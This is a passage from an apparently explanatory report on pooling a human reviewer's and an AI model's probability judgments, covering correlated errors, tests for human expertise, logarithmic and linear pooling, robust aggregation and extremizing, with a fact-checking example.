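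They also argue that λ stays roughly stable as AI improves. If a doctor knows a quarter of all the cues open to AI systems, then a model that picks cues from that pool at random will share about a quarter of its evidence with the doctor, however much it collects. But as the model collects more, it gains a larger share of the *doctor's* evidence. Say the doctor has 100 cues, 50 of them in a pool of 200 that models can reach. A model with 40 cues shares about 10 with the doctor, and a model with all 200 shares 50. λ is 25% both times, but the number of the doctor's cues that the model lacks falls from 90 to 50. Random picking is also a strong assumption, since models may first learn the cues that are easiest to find, which people are likely to know too. λ can also change if models gain access to new kinds of data or people change how they work.

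How much overlap matters depends on how rare the judges' target is. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, each judge flags 700 of the 1,000 who are sick and 9,990 of the 999,000 who are healthy, so a single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the judges are independent given the truth, both flag 490 sick people and only about 100 healthy ones. Two flags then mean an 83.1% chance, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

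Now let the AI system repeat the doctor's verdict in some share of cases and judge independently in the rest.

| Share of verdicts repeated | Sick, both flags | Healthy, both flags | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 490 | 100 | 83.1% |
| 10% | 511 | 1,089 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 543 | 2,572 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 595 | 5,045 | 10.5% |
| 100% | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |

If one judge repeats the other's verdict in one case out of ten, most of the benefit is lost, because independent false alarms coincide so rarely that even a few repeated ones outnumber them. An ordinary validation study would not detect this. Among 400 healthy patients, each judge would raise about four false alarms, too few to tell whether they tend to fall on the same people.

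### What people and image classifiers shared

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough early measurement. The researchers took 1,200 photographs of objects in 16 categories, such as bears, ovens and bicycles, and distorted each at four noise levels. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image networks (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogleNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19) classified the same images after varying amounts of extra training on noisy pictures.

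People report one answer and a rough confidence level, while a network produces a probability for each of the 16 categories. To compare them, the team assumed that each judge has a hidden score for every category, and that two judges' scores follow a joint normal distribution whose mean depends on whether the category is the true one. The correlation between their scores is therefore measured with the truth held fixed. It was near 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

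This is why a mixed pair could do better than two people or two networks, which is how Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity, as distinct from beating each member alone. But the mixed pair did better only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. Their formula for this range can be applied to a true-or-false question, using the correlations from their prediction: 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. For the mixed pair to do best, a person who is right 75% of the time then needs a machine that is right between about 70% and 83% of the time. If the machine is less accurate than that, two people would do better, and if it is more accurate, two machines would. With no correlation between person and machine, the range would widen to roughly 63% to 95%.

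In the full model, human confidence ratings also raised the pair's accuracy, from 92.8% to 93.3% on the least noisy images and from 73.8% to 74.8% on the noisiest. Without the networks' confidence or a correction for errors on particular categories, the gain on the noisiest images was five percentage points, from 63.6% to 68.6%. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) later combined the same judgments using a simple logistic regression and found that ignoring confidence altogether did not hurt the performance of human–machine pairs. The value of a confidence rating seems to depend partly on how the judgments are combined.

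These networks date from the 2010s, so their results are a poor guide to current machine performance, and the correlations may also be out of date. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found kappas close to zero between networks and people on line drawings and on pictures with swapped textures. On a newer test of how people and models group visual elements, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 between people and the strongest frontier models. Pairs of people averaged 0.49, although individual pairs ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. On that task, at least, these models' mistakes resemble a person's about as much as another person's do.

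### Estimates for language models

Early evidence on language models also favoured mixed teams. Yáñez and colleagues tested neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models, released in 2023, on telling real abstracts from altered ones. The models agreed more with each other than with the experts about which items were hard. Adding a human improved every team of models, even though the models were more accurate than the humans.

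The best recent estimate for AI oversight comes from Shi and colleagues, who compared the majority answer of three human raters with the answers of Claude Sonnet and Gemini on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The correlation φ in whether answers were right or wrong was 0.41 between humans and a model and 0.60 between the two models. The humans were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the 3,957 items. Given their accuracies of 62.5% and 65.3%, this share would have been 21.7% if their errors were independent, so shared errors reduced the possible corrections by about two fifths. Items where only the humans were right were relatively common for deceptive behaviour, while on bias and fairness the model alone was more often right. On different tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the AI erred and the humans didn't on only 8.9% of items.

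The 0.41 and the 0.4 for image networks measure different things. The 0.41 comes from right-or-wrong records, which discard detail and so lower the correlation. If hidden, normally distributed scores lie behind the answers, a φ of 0.41 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the scores. Taking a majority of three removes some of individual raters' random errors, so a single reviewer's errors would probably correlate less with the model's.

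In everyday reasoning, people may have even less to add to a model's judgment. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to problems that sometimes differed by a single word. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, the answers of one fairly small model, Gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual participants' answers as strongly as the participants' answers did with one another.

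### Testing whether the reviewer adds anything

A developer may not need to know the exact correlation to find out whether the reviewer has useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy isn't enough, because a reviewer can be wrong more often than the model and still notice things that the model can't detect.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test this directly. Their null hypothesis is that once the information available to an algorithm is fixed, the human's judgment is independent of the outcome. The test has four steps:

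1. Find pairs of cases that look identical, or nearly so, in the algorithm's data.
2. Swap the human's two judgments within each pair with probability one half.
3. Repeat this to create many artificial datasets, and count the human's errors in each.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real judgments have fewer errors than almost all the artificial ones.

If the human knows nothing beyond the algorithm's data, it shouldn't matter which of two identical-looking cases got which judgment.

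They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score calculated from nine patient characteristics. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were correct for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct for 79%. The doctors were deliberately cautious and admitted 99% of the patients who needed it, compared with 73% under that rule. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added an error in 21 pairs and removed one in only 2. If swaps were equally likely to add or remove an error, a split at least this favourable to the doctors would occur about three times in 100,000.

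So the doctors knew something that no algorithm could learn from those nine characteristics, though a model given the full medical record might learn it. To test against a particular model, one can pair cases that received the same prediction from it. For the fact-checkers, this means pairing claims to which the model gave the same probability and checking whether the reviewer tends to give the higher number to the false one. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, testing whether their actions predict students' later outcomes beyond what administrative data can explain.

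Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't show how much the human adds. To measure that, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the best score achievable from the model's output alone with the best achievable when the human's judgment is added. In practice, this means fitting two prediction models to labelled cases, one using only the model's output and the other also using the human's judgment, and comparing their scores on held-out cases.

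In the website example, the model gave 70% to 500 claims, of which 350 were false, so its average Brier score on them is 0.21. If the model and the reviewer are independent given the truth, 90% of the claims that also got the reviewer's 80% are false, compared with 61% of the rest. Using those figures instead of 70% lowers the average score to 0.191, so knowing whether the reviewer said 80% improves it by 0.019. With the misleading website, 70% of these claims are false whether or not the reviewer said 80%, so knowing the reviewer's answer doesn't improve the score.

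In a chest X-ray task that used blood tests as the ground truth, Guo and colleagues found that radiologists' reports and each of five image models contained information the other lacked. In a deepfake-detection task, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, and people's own judgments contained about 15%. The judgments of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained only about 30%, so people did not use most of what the predictions could have added.

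One model can offer people much more complementary information than another yet improve their estimates only slightly more. In an experiment with 421 people estimating house prices, Guo and colleagues built two equally accurate models, one of which used two features that participants couldn't interpret. By their measure, which is based on squared error, that model offered about 75% more information that people lacked than the other did. It reduced participants' percentage error by 6.2 points, and the other model reduced it by 6.0.

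### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious reason human and model err together is that they see the same input. A shadow that hides a tumour on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the image model. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, when human and model see the same input, one method that assumes independence becomes increasingly miscalibrated as the model approaches the best possible classifier. Such a classifier already uses all the relevant information in the input, but the method still counts the human's answer as new evidence. A person who has information from outside the image, such as from a conversation with the patient, can still add something.

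Training on human labels is another cause of shared mistakes. If earlier reviewers accepted any date they found in an encyclopedia, a fact-checking model trained on their verdicts will learn to do the same. Using those verdicts as reference labels also hides the shared mistakes by counting them as right answers. If the labels repeated half of the 36 shared mistakes in the table of 400 claims, kappa would fall from 0.26 to 0.12. Random label errors have the opposite effect, because when the label is wrong on a claim both judges got right, both appear to be wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, kappa would rise to about 0.33.

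Reviewers may also consult an AI system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are more accurate and when they share a developer or architecture. A reviewer who checks claims with a chatbot from the company that built the fact-checker may therefore add little more than running the fact-checker again would. Similarly, in data from Shi and colleagues, unaided raters were right 36.7% of the time on questions that Sonnet got wrong, while raters who had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. The drop is large, although the comparison was not designed to isolate cause and effect. Developers who want an independent opinion should ask reviewers which tools they used for each claim, and estimate the correlation separately for judgments made with and without AI help.

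## Pooling the two probabilities into one

If the reviewer and the model erred independently, their corrected figures of 63% and 70% would combine to 80%. If their evidence overlaps, the combined figure should usually be lower, by an amount that depends on how strongly their errors correlate and how informative each one is.

### Three rules and what speaks for each

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2016), a survey in *The Oxford Handbook of Probability and Philosophy*, focuses on three kinds of rule. Below, p is the reviewer's probability that the claim is false, q is the model's, and w is a weight between 0 and 1.

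- The *linear pool* averages the probabilities: pooled = wp + (1−w)q. With equal weights, the bridge claim gets 66.5%.
- The *logarithmic pool*, also called geometric, averages the log-odds: log-odds(pooled) = w log-odds(p) + (1−w) log-odds(q). With equal weights, this gives 66.6%.
- *Multiplicative pooling* adds the log-odds and subtracts those of the base rate once: log-odds(pooled) = log-odds(p) + log-odds(q) − log-odds(base rate). This is the rule that gives 80%.

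The linear pool *preserves marginals*: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the judges gave to that event, however finely the alternatives are divided. If the judges give a probability for each year the bridge might have opened, the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean for each year and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Year of opening | Reviewer | Model | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
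|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 (claim true) | 37% | 30% | 33.5% | 47% |
| 1931 | 60% | 10% | 35% | 34% |
| 1933 | 3% | 60% | 31.5% | 19% |

In the linear pool, the claim is still false with probability 66.5%. In the logarithmic pool, that probability drops from 67% to 53% because 1932 is the only year to which both judges give substantial probability. The drop may be reasonable, but a developer should know that the result depends on which alternatives are listed.

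The logarithmic pool is *externally Bayesian*. If both judges would read new evidence in the same way, updating their probabilities before pooling gives the same result as updating the pooled probability afterwards. The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose one judge says 10% and the other 90%, and a new document multiplies the odds by 9. Averaging first gives 50%, which the document raises to 90%. Updating first gives 50% and 98.8%, which average to 74%.

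Multiplicative pooling is best justified when the judges' evidence is independent given the truth, because it then gives exactly the probability that someone with all the evidence would reach. If both judges have read the same document, pooling counts it twice. A developer who knows how much the document should shift the probability can correct this by subtracting its log-odds once, as with the base rate, but usually nobody knows that amount.

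### Why an average of calibrated judges is underconfident

Averaging two different calibrated probabilities gives a result that is systematically too close to the base rate. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have positive weight.

*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) illustrates this with a weather example in which a long period is divided into three equal parts. One forecaster gives a one-in-three chance of rain every day in the first two parts and a two-in-three chance in the last. The other gives two in three in the first part and one in three after that. Both are calibrated, because it rains on two thirds of the days in the first and last parts and never in the middle.

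| Part of the period | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Middle third | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Last third | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

It rains on 44% of all days. The average is on the correct side of 44% every time, but never far enough from it.

The proof compares the average's real Brier score with the score its own numbers imply. A calibrated forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and in general a calibrated p scores p(1−p). If both judges are calibrated, expanding the square for the pool wp + (1−w)q shows that its real score is better than its numbers imply by

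2w(1−w) × the average of (p−q)².

This is positive whenever both judges have some weight and sometimes differ. In the rain example, the average scores 0.204, while calibrated forecasts with the same numbers would score 0.241. So the pool isn't calibrated. Recalibrating it would improve the score further, and among calibrated forecasts of the same events, a better score always means numbers further from the base rate. The pool's numbers must therefore have been too close to it.

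Satopää and Ungar extended the theorem from probabilities to forecasts of quantities and tested it on predictions of concrete strength. They fitted two regression models, each using four of eight properties of the mixture. The models had average squared errors of 188 and 186, and averaging their forecasts reduced the error to 156. Taking a weighted average and multiplying its distance from the overall mean by 1.7 reduced the error to 133, compared with 111 for a model that used all eight properties. When the two models shared half their properties, the average had an error of 177, and the best factor was only 1.4, which reduced the error to 170. Overlapping evidence reduced the benefit of both combining the models and correcting the average.

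Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to pass the average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, whose two parameters are fitted to past cases. With both parameters at 2, an average x becomes 3x² − 2x³, so the bridge claim goes from 66.5% to 74%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, notes that unequal parameters allow an asymmetric correction and that the method also works for judges who are not calibrated. Moving a pooled probability towards 0 or 1 like this is a form of *extremizing*, which has been tested on crowds in forecasting tournaments.

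### Weights for two judges who share evidence

With only two judges, we can work out the right weights directly. Suppose half of all claims are false and both judges are calibrated. Suppose also that, among false claims, the human's log-odds L_H and the machine's log-odds L_M follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations s_H and s_M and correlation r. Among true claims, the means have the opposite sign and everything else is the same.

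The spread of a calibrated judge's log-odds determines their average. If the log-odds average m on false claims and −m on true ones, with standard deviation s, then a stated value L is exp(2mL/s²) times as common among false claims as among true ones. For a calibrated judge, the logarithm of that ratio must equal L, so m = s²/2. Calibrated judges with a larger spread are therefore more accurate. A judge with a spread of 1.35 is right on 75% of claims, and one with a spread of 1.83 is right on 82%.

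The next step is to isolate what the reviewer adds. Take the reviewer's log-odds and subtract the part that one could predict from the model's:

N = L_H − r(s_H/s_M) L_M.

With the truth fixed, N is independent of L_M, so its evidence simply adds to the model's. On false claims N averages (s_H² − r s_H s_M)/2, and its variance is s_H²(1 − r²). As before, each unit is worth twice the mean divided by the variance, which comes to (1 − r s_M/s_H)/(1 − r²). Adding this multiple of N to L_M and collecting terms gives

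log-odds(pooled) = w_H L_H + w_M L_M,

w_H = (1 − r s_M/s_H)/(1 − r²),

w_M = (1 − r s_H/s_M)/(1 − r²).

Satopää and Ungar give a rule of the same form for forecasts of quantities. If the base rate isn't 50%, one subtracts its log-odds from both judges' log-odds before weighting them, then adds it back at the end.

When the judges are equally informative, both weights reduce to 1/(1 + r). Pooling is then multiplicative when r is 0 and approaches an equal average of the log-odds as r approaches 1. For the bridge claim, the corrected log-odds are 0.535 and 0.847, which sum to 1.382.

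| Correlation r | Weight of each judge | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 69% |
| near 1 | 0.50 | 67% |

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible given the measurements on images and AI oversight, and it puts the probability that the claim is false at about 72%. Correcting for the reviewer's overconfidence lowered the original 90% to 80%, and allowing for shared error lowered it to about 72%. The claim therefore no longer meets the developer's 85% threshold for striking it.

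The reviewer has raised the model's 70% by only two points. If r were above 0.63, the reviewer's 63% would lower the model's 70%, even though both judges lean towards "false", because when two judges have mostly the same evidence, one being less convinced is a reason for doubt.

The pooled figure is not very sensitive to the correlation r. Values of r between 0.4 and 0.6 give 70% to 73%, so a rough estimate of r is much better than assuming independence. With r at 0.5, two equal judges provide as much information as 1.33 independent ones, as with the doctor and the model that shared half their cues. If each judge is right on 75% of claims, pooling raises this to about 78%, compared with 83% if their errors were independent.

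The correlation can also be negative, in which case each judge gets a weight above 1. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes both possibilities for medical tests. If one test is more likely to give a false positive when another does, treating them as independent moves the probability too far. Two tests may instead complement each other by detecting different subtypes of a disease.

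If the model is much better than the reviewer, with twice the spread, and r is 0.4, the reviewer's weight is (1 − 0.8)/0.84, or 0.24, and the model's is (1 − 0.2)/0.84, or 0.95. The bridge claim happens to get 72% again, because the judges agree and the model's larger weight offsets the reviewer's smaller one. The weights matter more when the judges disagree. If the reviewer had put the probability of "false" at 37% rather than 63%, the pooled probability would be 55% with equal judges and r at 0.5, but 66% with these weights.

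### When a judge's weight turns negative

The weaker judge's weight falls as the correlation rises. If that judge is the reviewer, the weight reaches zero at r = s_H/s_M, which is 0.5 if the model has twice the reviewer's spread. At that point, the reviewer's probability adds no information about the claim to the model's. If each judge's log-odds are a sum of independent cues of equal strength, this happens when the model has every cue the reviewer has, which is also when shared cues produce their highest possible correlation.

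A negative weight therefore requires more than shared cues. It can arise when the model gives too much weight to a cue that the reviewer also responds to. Suppose clumsy writing in a claim raises both the model's probability and the reviewer's suspicion. The reviewer relies on the writing alone, while the model also uses historical records but gives the writing too much weight. If the model's probability is 70% and the reviewer is very suspicious, the writing probably accounts for much of the 70%, and the records contributed little. Subtracting part of the reviewer's log-odds corrects for the excess weight on the writing.

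With more than two judges, overlap alone can produce negative weights. Satopää and Ungar simulated five forecasters, the first of whom had only information that the other four also had. The best rule added the other four forecasts and subtracted three times the first, because the sum counts the shared information four times. Its average squared error was 0.68, compared with 0.78 for their best alternative without negative weights.

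The correlations in that simulation were known exactly, but in practice a developer has to estimate them. Suppose a developer estimates r at 0.6 from 100 false claims and 100 true ones, and the model has twice the reviewer's spread. The reviewer's weight would be −0.31, but the 95% interval for r runs from 0.50 to 0.68, so the weight could be anywhere from about zero to −0.68. The reviewer may also judge some claims differently from most. If they usually go by the writing but this time find the bridge's opening announcement and put the probability that the claim is false at 99%, a weight of −0.31 turns the model's 70% into 38%. Strong evidence against a false claim would then make the system more likely to accept it.

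For a fact-checking system, it is safer to treat a negative estimate of the reviewer's weight as zero and use the model's probability alone. This loses a little accuracy if the true weight is negative, but it avoids a rule that moves the pooled probability further from the reviewer's judgment as the reviewer becomes more certain.

### When the reviewer gives only a verdict

Many reviewers answer "true" or "false" and never state a confidence. The method of Kerrigan and colleagues replaces the missing number with the reviewer's confusion matrix. For a claim with two possible answers, it multiplies the model's calibrated odds by

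(share of false claims the reviewer calls "false") / (share of true claims the reviewer calls "false").

A reviewer who is right 75% of the time on both kinds of claim has a ratio of 3. If they call the bridge claim false, the model's odds that it is false rise from 2.33 to 7, or a probability of 87.5%. If they call it true, the odds fall to 0.78, or 44%, and the combined answer changes to "true". With two possible answers, this reviewer's disagreement changes the combined answer whenever the model's confidence is below 75%.

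The 87.5% is well above the 80% from multiplying the corrected figures because the matrix describes the reviewer's verdicts on average. The reviewer was only 63% sure about the bridge, and the method cannot use that figure.

With more possible answers, the same calculation is repeated for each one. In one example, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear "dog", while the classifier's calibrated probability for "bear" was 78%. After combining the two, "bear" was still the most likely answer, at 74%. Across two sets of images, the combinations made far fewer errors than either people or classifiers alone.

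| Images | Person's errors | Classifier's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted photographs (ImageNet-16H) | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

The method beats both the person and the classifier after very few labelled images, even though a confusion matrix for 16 categories has 256 entries. It can do so because it starts from a prior in which the person is about as accurate as the classifier was in training, and the labels only adjust that prior. The classifier's probabilities also help. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the classifier's predicted label, as they did for the person, the combination failed to beat the person and the classifier on the small photographs.

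The formula assumes that the person and the classifier err independently given the truth. Kerrigan and colleagues considered the dependence in their data relatively weak, but Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation near 0.4 between people's and networks' scores on the distorted photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues showed that the formula double-counts evidence that both the person and the classifier have seen. If a model has used all the evidence about the bridge correctly and arrived at 70%, a reviewer's "false" based on the same evidence should not change that figure, but the formula raises it to 87.5%.

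They tested this on the distorted photographs by varying one classifier's temperature, which changes its calibration but not its answers, and combining each version with a person's label. If the independence assumption held, the best-calibrated version should have given the best combination, but it never did. The most accurate combination came from a version with a calibration error of 0.22, and the best-calibrated combination came from one with an error of 0.10. This is compatible with the earlier result that calibrated confidence combines better than extreme over- or underconfidence, because the best setting can lie between perfect calibration and either extreme. The two-judge rule would explain the result if the better versions were underconfident, because the model's log-odds should get a weight below 1 when the judges share evidence, and raising the temperature has the same effect.

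Nalisnick and colleagues then used HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images that come with the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. They simulated the humans with other models, which let them control each one's inputs. When the simulated human had only the patient data, the best-calibrated image classifier gave the combination with the best accuracy, calibration error and log-likelihood. When the simulated human was a copy of the image classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. Results fell in between when the simulated human had both the image and the patient data. Real doctors don't fit these categories as neatly, but the experiment supports using the confusion-matrix method mainly for people who have information the model lacks.

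### Fitting the weights to data

A developer with jointly labelled claims can also skip the formulas and fit a logistic regression:

log-odds(pooled) = a + b_H L_H + b_M L_M.

If the log-odds are jointly normal, as assumed above, the best rule has exactly this form, so the regression can estimate the weights without a separate measurement of r. It can also recalibrate the reviewer's judgments. If it is fitted to the reviewer's raw log-odds instead of the corrected ones, it should give them a weight of about 0.26, the correction slope of 0.39 times the pooling weight of 0.67.

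Learning the combination by regression avoids the double counting in the confusion-matrix method. If the model already uses everything the reviewer knows, the regression can set the reviewer's weight to zero. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a learned combination can be ideally calibrated when the model is, whereas the confusion-matrix result can't be if the reviewer distinguishes between cases using the same features as the model.

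Regression needs more labels. Kerrigan and colleagues found that it needed many more than their method did, but their regression had 288 parameters because it covered 16 categories, and a true-or-false question needs only three. If two judges are each right 75% of the time and r is 0.5, fitting the regression to 400 claims would estimate each weight of 0.67 to within about 0.23, compared with about 0.46 for 100 claims. The errors in the two weights partly cancel when the judges agree, so with 400 claims and the intercept fixed at zero, the bridge's 72% would be uncertain by about four points in either direction.

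With few labels, one can pull the fitted weights towards a reasonable starting value, such as 0.67 for each judge, and forbid negative weights. With more labels, it helps to check whether one pair of weights suits all claims. In the example of the website with wrong dates, the judges shared false alarms but no other mistakes, a pattern that a single correlation describes badly. Adding a term for claims where both judges relied on the same website would help more than estimating the average weights more precisely.

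### Pooling without jointly labelled claims

If the truth is unknown for the claims that both judges rated, the weights can't be fitted to those claims. *Robust aggregation* instead looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. The usual measure is *regret*, the rule's average Brier score minus the average score of someone who sees both judges' evidence and knows exactly how it relates to the truth.

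Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, trace the problem to Arieli and colleagues (2018), who considered two calibrated judges whose evidence is independent given the truth, when the base rate is unknown. One of Arieli and colleagues' rules estimates the base rate as the average of the two judgments. It gives the bridge claim 67%, because two judges who both lean towards "false" may only be reflecting that most claims are false. The rule's regret never exceeds 0.0260, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. Chen and colleagues guarantee just under 0.0226 with an explicit formula that takes a weighted sum of the log-odds.

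These guarantees are for a developer who doesn't know the base rate. A developer who does know it can add the log-odds when the evidence is independent, with no regret. Overlapping evidence is harder to guard against. If one judge knows everything the other knows but the developer can't tell which judge that is, the best guarantee is again 0.0225. If the judges' evidence may be related in any way, the best guarantee is 0.25, which the developer achieves by always answering 50%.

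To see why nothing better is possible, suppose the claim could refer to either of two bridges, only one of which opened in 1932. The reviewer knows which bridge the claim is about, and the model has data on which one opened in 1932. Each can assign the claim only a 50% probability, although their combined information would settle the question. No formula can recover the answer from two figures of 50%. A rule that protects against such cases must also ignore both judges in ordinary cases.

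For two judges who are each right on 75% of claims, with r at 0.5, the best pooling improves the average Brier score from about 0.17 to 0.15. Even a guarantee that limits the worst-case loss to 0.0225 is therefore weak, because that loss is as large as the whole gain.

Guo, Li and Mu use the frequency of each pair of judgments, which developers often know. They assume only that each judge is calibrated, work out which true probabilities are consistent with that, and use a linear programme to find the decisions with the best worst-case result across those probabilities. In the rain example, only one set of probabilities is consistent. Forecaster A's 67% fixes the chance of rain in the last third and forecaster B's 67% fixes it in the first, so A's 33% is correct only if it never rains in the middle third. The same reasoning solves the 240 claims that Peng and colleagues used in their theorem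 to show that every fixed rule fails, and it needs no labels for any pair. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule now depends on how often the pairs occur.

With exactly calibrated judges, the guaranteed result is at least as good as using the better judge alone. But calibration seldom determines the pooled probability precisely. In the earlier example with 2,000 claims and independent judges, 155 claims received both the reviewer's 80% and the model's 70%. Given the counts and the judges' calibration at those two values, anywhere from 35% to 100% of the 155 could be false. Labeling a few dozen such claims would narrow the range far more than any further theory.

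*Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) requires the pooled judge to be calibrated as well. It assumes that the developer knows how often each kind of case occurs and what probability each judge gives it, but not the true probability for that kind. If the pooled judge may randomize, an efficient algorithm can build one that no other calibrated judge improves on. The same case could then get 60% on one run and 75% on another. If the same case must always get the same number, even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. This is true even with only two judges, one of whom always gives the base rate.

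Another solution is to have one judge predict another's forecast, as *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Suppose three independent costs determine how far a project goes over budget. The reviewer knows that the first adds 2 million and the third adds 3 million, and forecasts 5 million. The model has data showing that the second adds 1 million and the third adds 3 million, and forecasts 4 million. Adding the forecasts gives 9 million, which counts the third cost twice. The reviewer predicts that the model will forecast 3 million, because the third cost is the only part of the model's information they can see. Subtracting this prediction from the sum gives the correct total of 6 million.

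For true-or-false claims, the subtraction is only approximate, because a reviewer who thinks a claim is false will also expect the model's private evidence to count against it. The reviewer also needs a fair idea of what information the model has. Reviewers who have worked with a model for months may have this. A developer can check without any labels by comparing the reviewers' predictions of the model's answers with its actual answers.

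## When to push a pooled probability towards certainty

Averaging the log-odds of the two corrected judgments on the bridge gives 67%, and allowing for a correlation of 0.5 between the judges' errors raises this to 72%. Forecasting researchers usually extremize a pool in this way by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor d:

log-odds(pooled) = d × average log-odds.

The bridge's average log-odds is 0.691. Multiplying it by a factor d of 1 leaves the pool at 67%, a factor of 1.33 gives 72%, and a factor of 2 gives 80%, which would be right if the judges' errors were unrelated. A factor below 1 *anti-extremizes*, meaning it moves the pool towards 50%. Some papers call d an exponent, because multiplying the log-odds by d raises the odds to the power d.

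Most evidence on extremizing comes from crowds predicting world events, where factors of about 1.5 have improved accuracy. A developer with one reviewer and one model can use such a factor only if the reasons it worked for crowds also apply to a pair.

### Why averages are too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace the problem to two causes. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, but one forecaster says 81% and another says 99%. Their errors are equal in log-odds, but their average is 90% because the scale leaves little room for error above 95%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 95%, and the median of a larger group would also stay close to 95%.

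The other cause is that forecasters allow for what they don't know. Imagine ten forecasters who each have a different piece of evidence and each rightly say 60%. If the ten pieces are independent given the truth, someone who had them all could multiply the ten odds of 1.5 and reach 98%. But the average, the median and the average log-odds all stay at 60%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* makes the general point that if forecasters use their information accurately, a rule that always stays between the lowest and the highest forecast wastes some of it.

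Baron and colleagues suggest using the median to separate the two problems, because it avoids the effect of random error but not the effect of missing evidence. If a crowd's median needed a factor of 1.5 and its average probability needed 2, random error would probably account for the difference. This comparison is impossible with one reviewer and one model, because the median of two numbers is their average. But pooling in log-odds already avoids most of the effect of random error, so the factor d mainly has to make up for the evidence that each judge lacks.

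### What the Good Judgment Project found

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers to predict geopolitical events. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five university teams compete to give the most accurate probabilities, and the project won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project collected over a million forecasts on more than 500 events.

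The project ran experiments inside the tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which included 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. The first year began with 2,246 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, alone but with a view of the crowd's forecasts, in teams of up to 25, or in a prediction market. In the second year, the 60 best performers formed five elite teams of "superforecasters".

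Individual volunteers were well calibrated by the standards of such studies, but every group whose calibration the researchers plotted was somewhat overconfident. Forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Yet the project's best algorithm extremized the pooled forecast. Averaging cancels much of the error in individual forecasts but does not add up their evidence, so the average can be underconfident even when the individuals are overconfident.

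The algorithm averaged the log-odds and multiplied the result by a fitted factor. It also discounted older forecasts and gave more weight to people who had better records or put in more effort. In the 2019 account, it beat the simple average of forecasts in a control condition by up to 60%, but only part of that gain came from extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a simpler rule whose only parameter was the factor. It outperformed several widely used methods on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. However, the forecasts covered only 69 events, and the number of events limits how precisely anyone can estimate the factor, however many experts take part.

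How forecasts are pooled can matter more than how they are collected. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events by trading in a market or stating probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities, but team forecasts beat the market once the researchers weighted and recalibrated them. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues offer an explanation from similar tournaments: simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods also extract information spread across forecasters.

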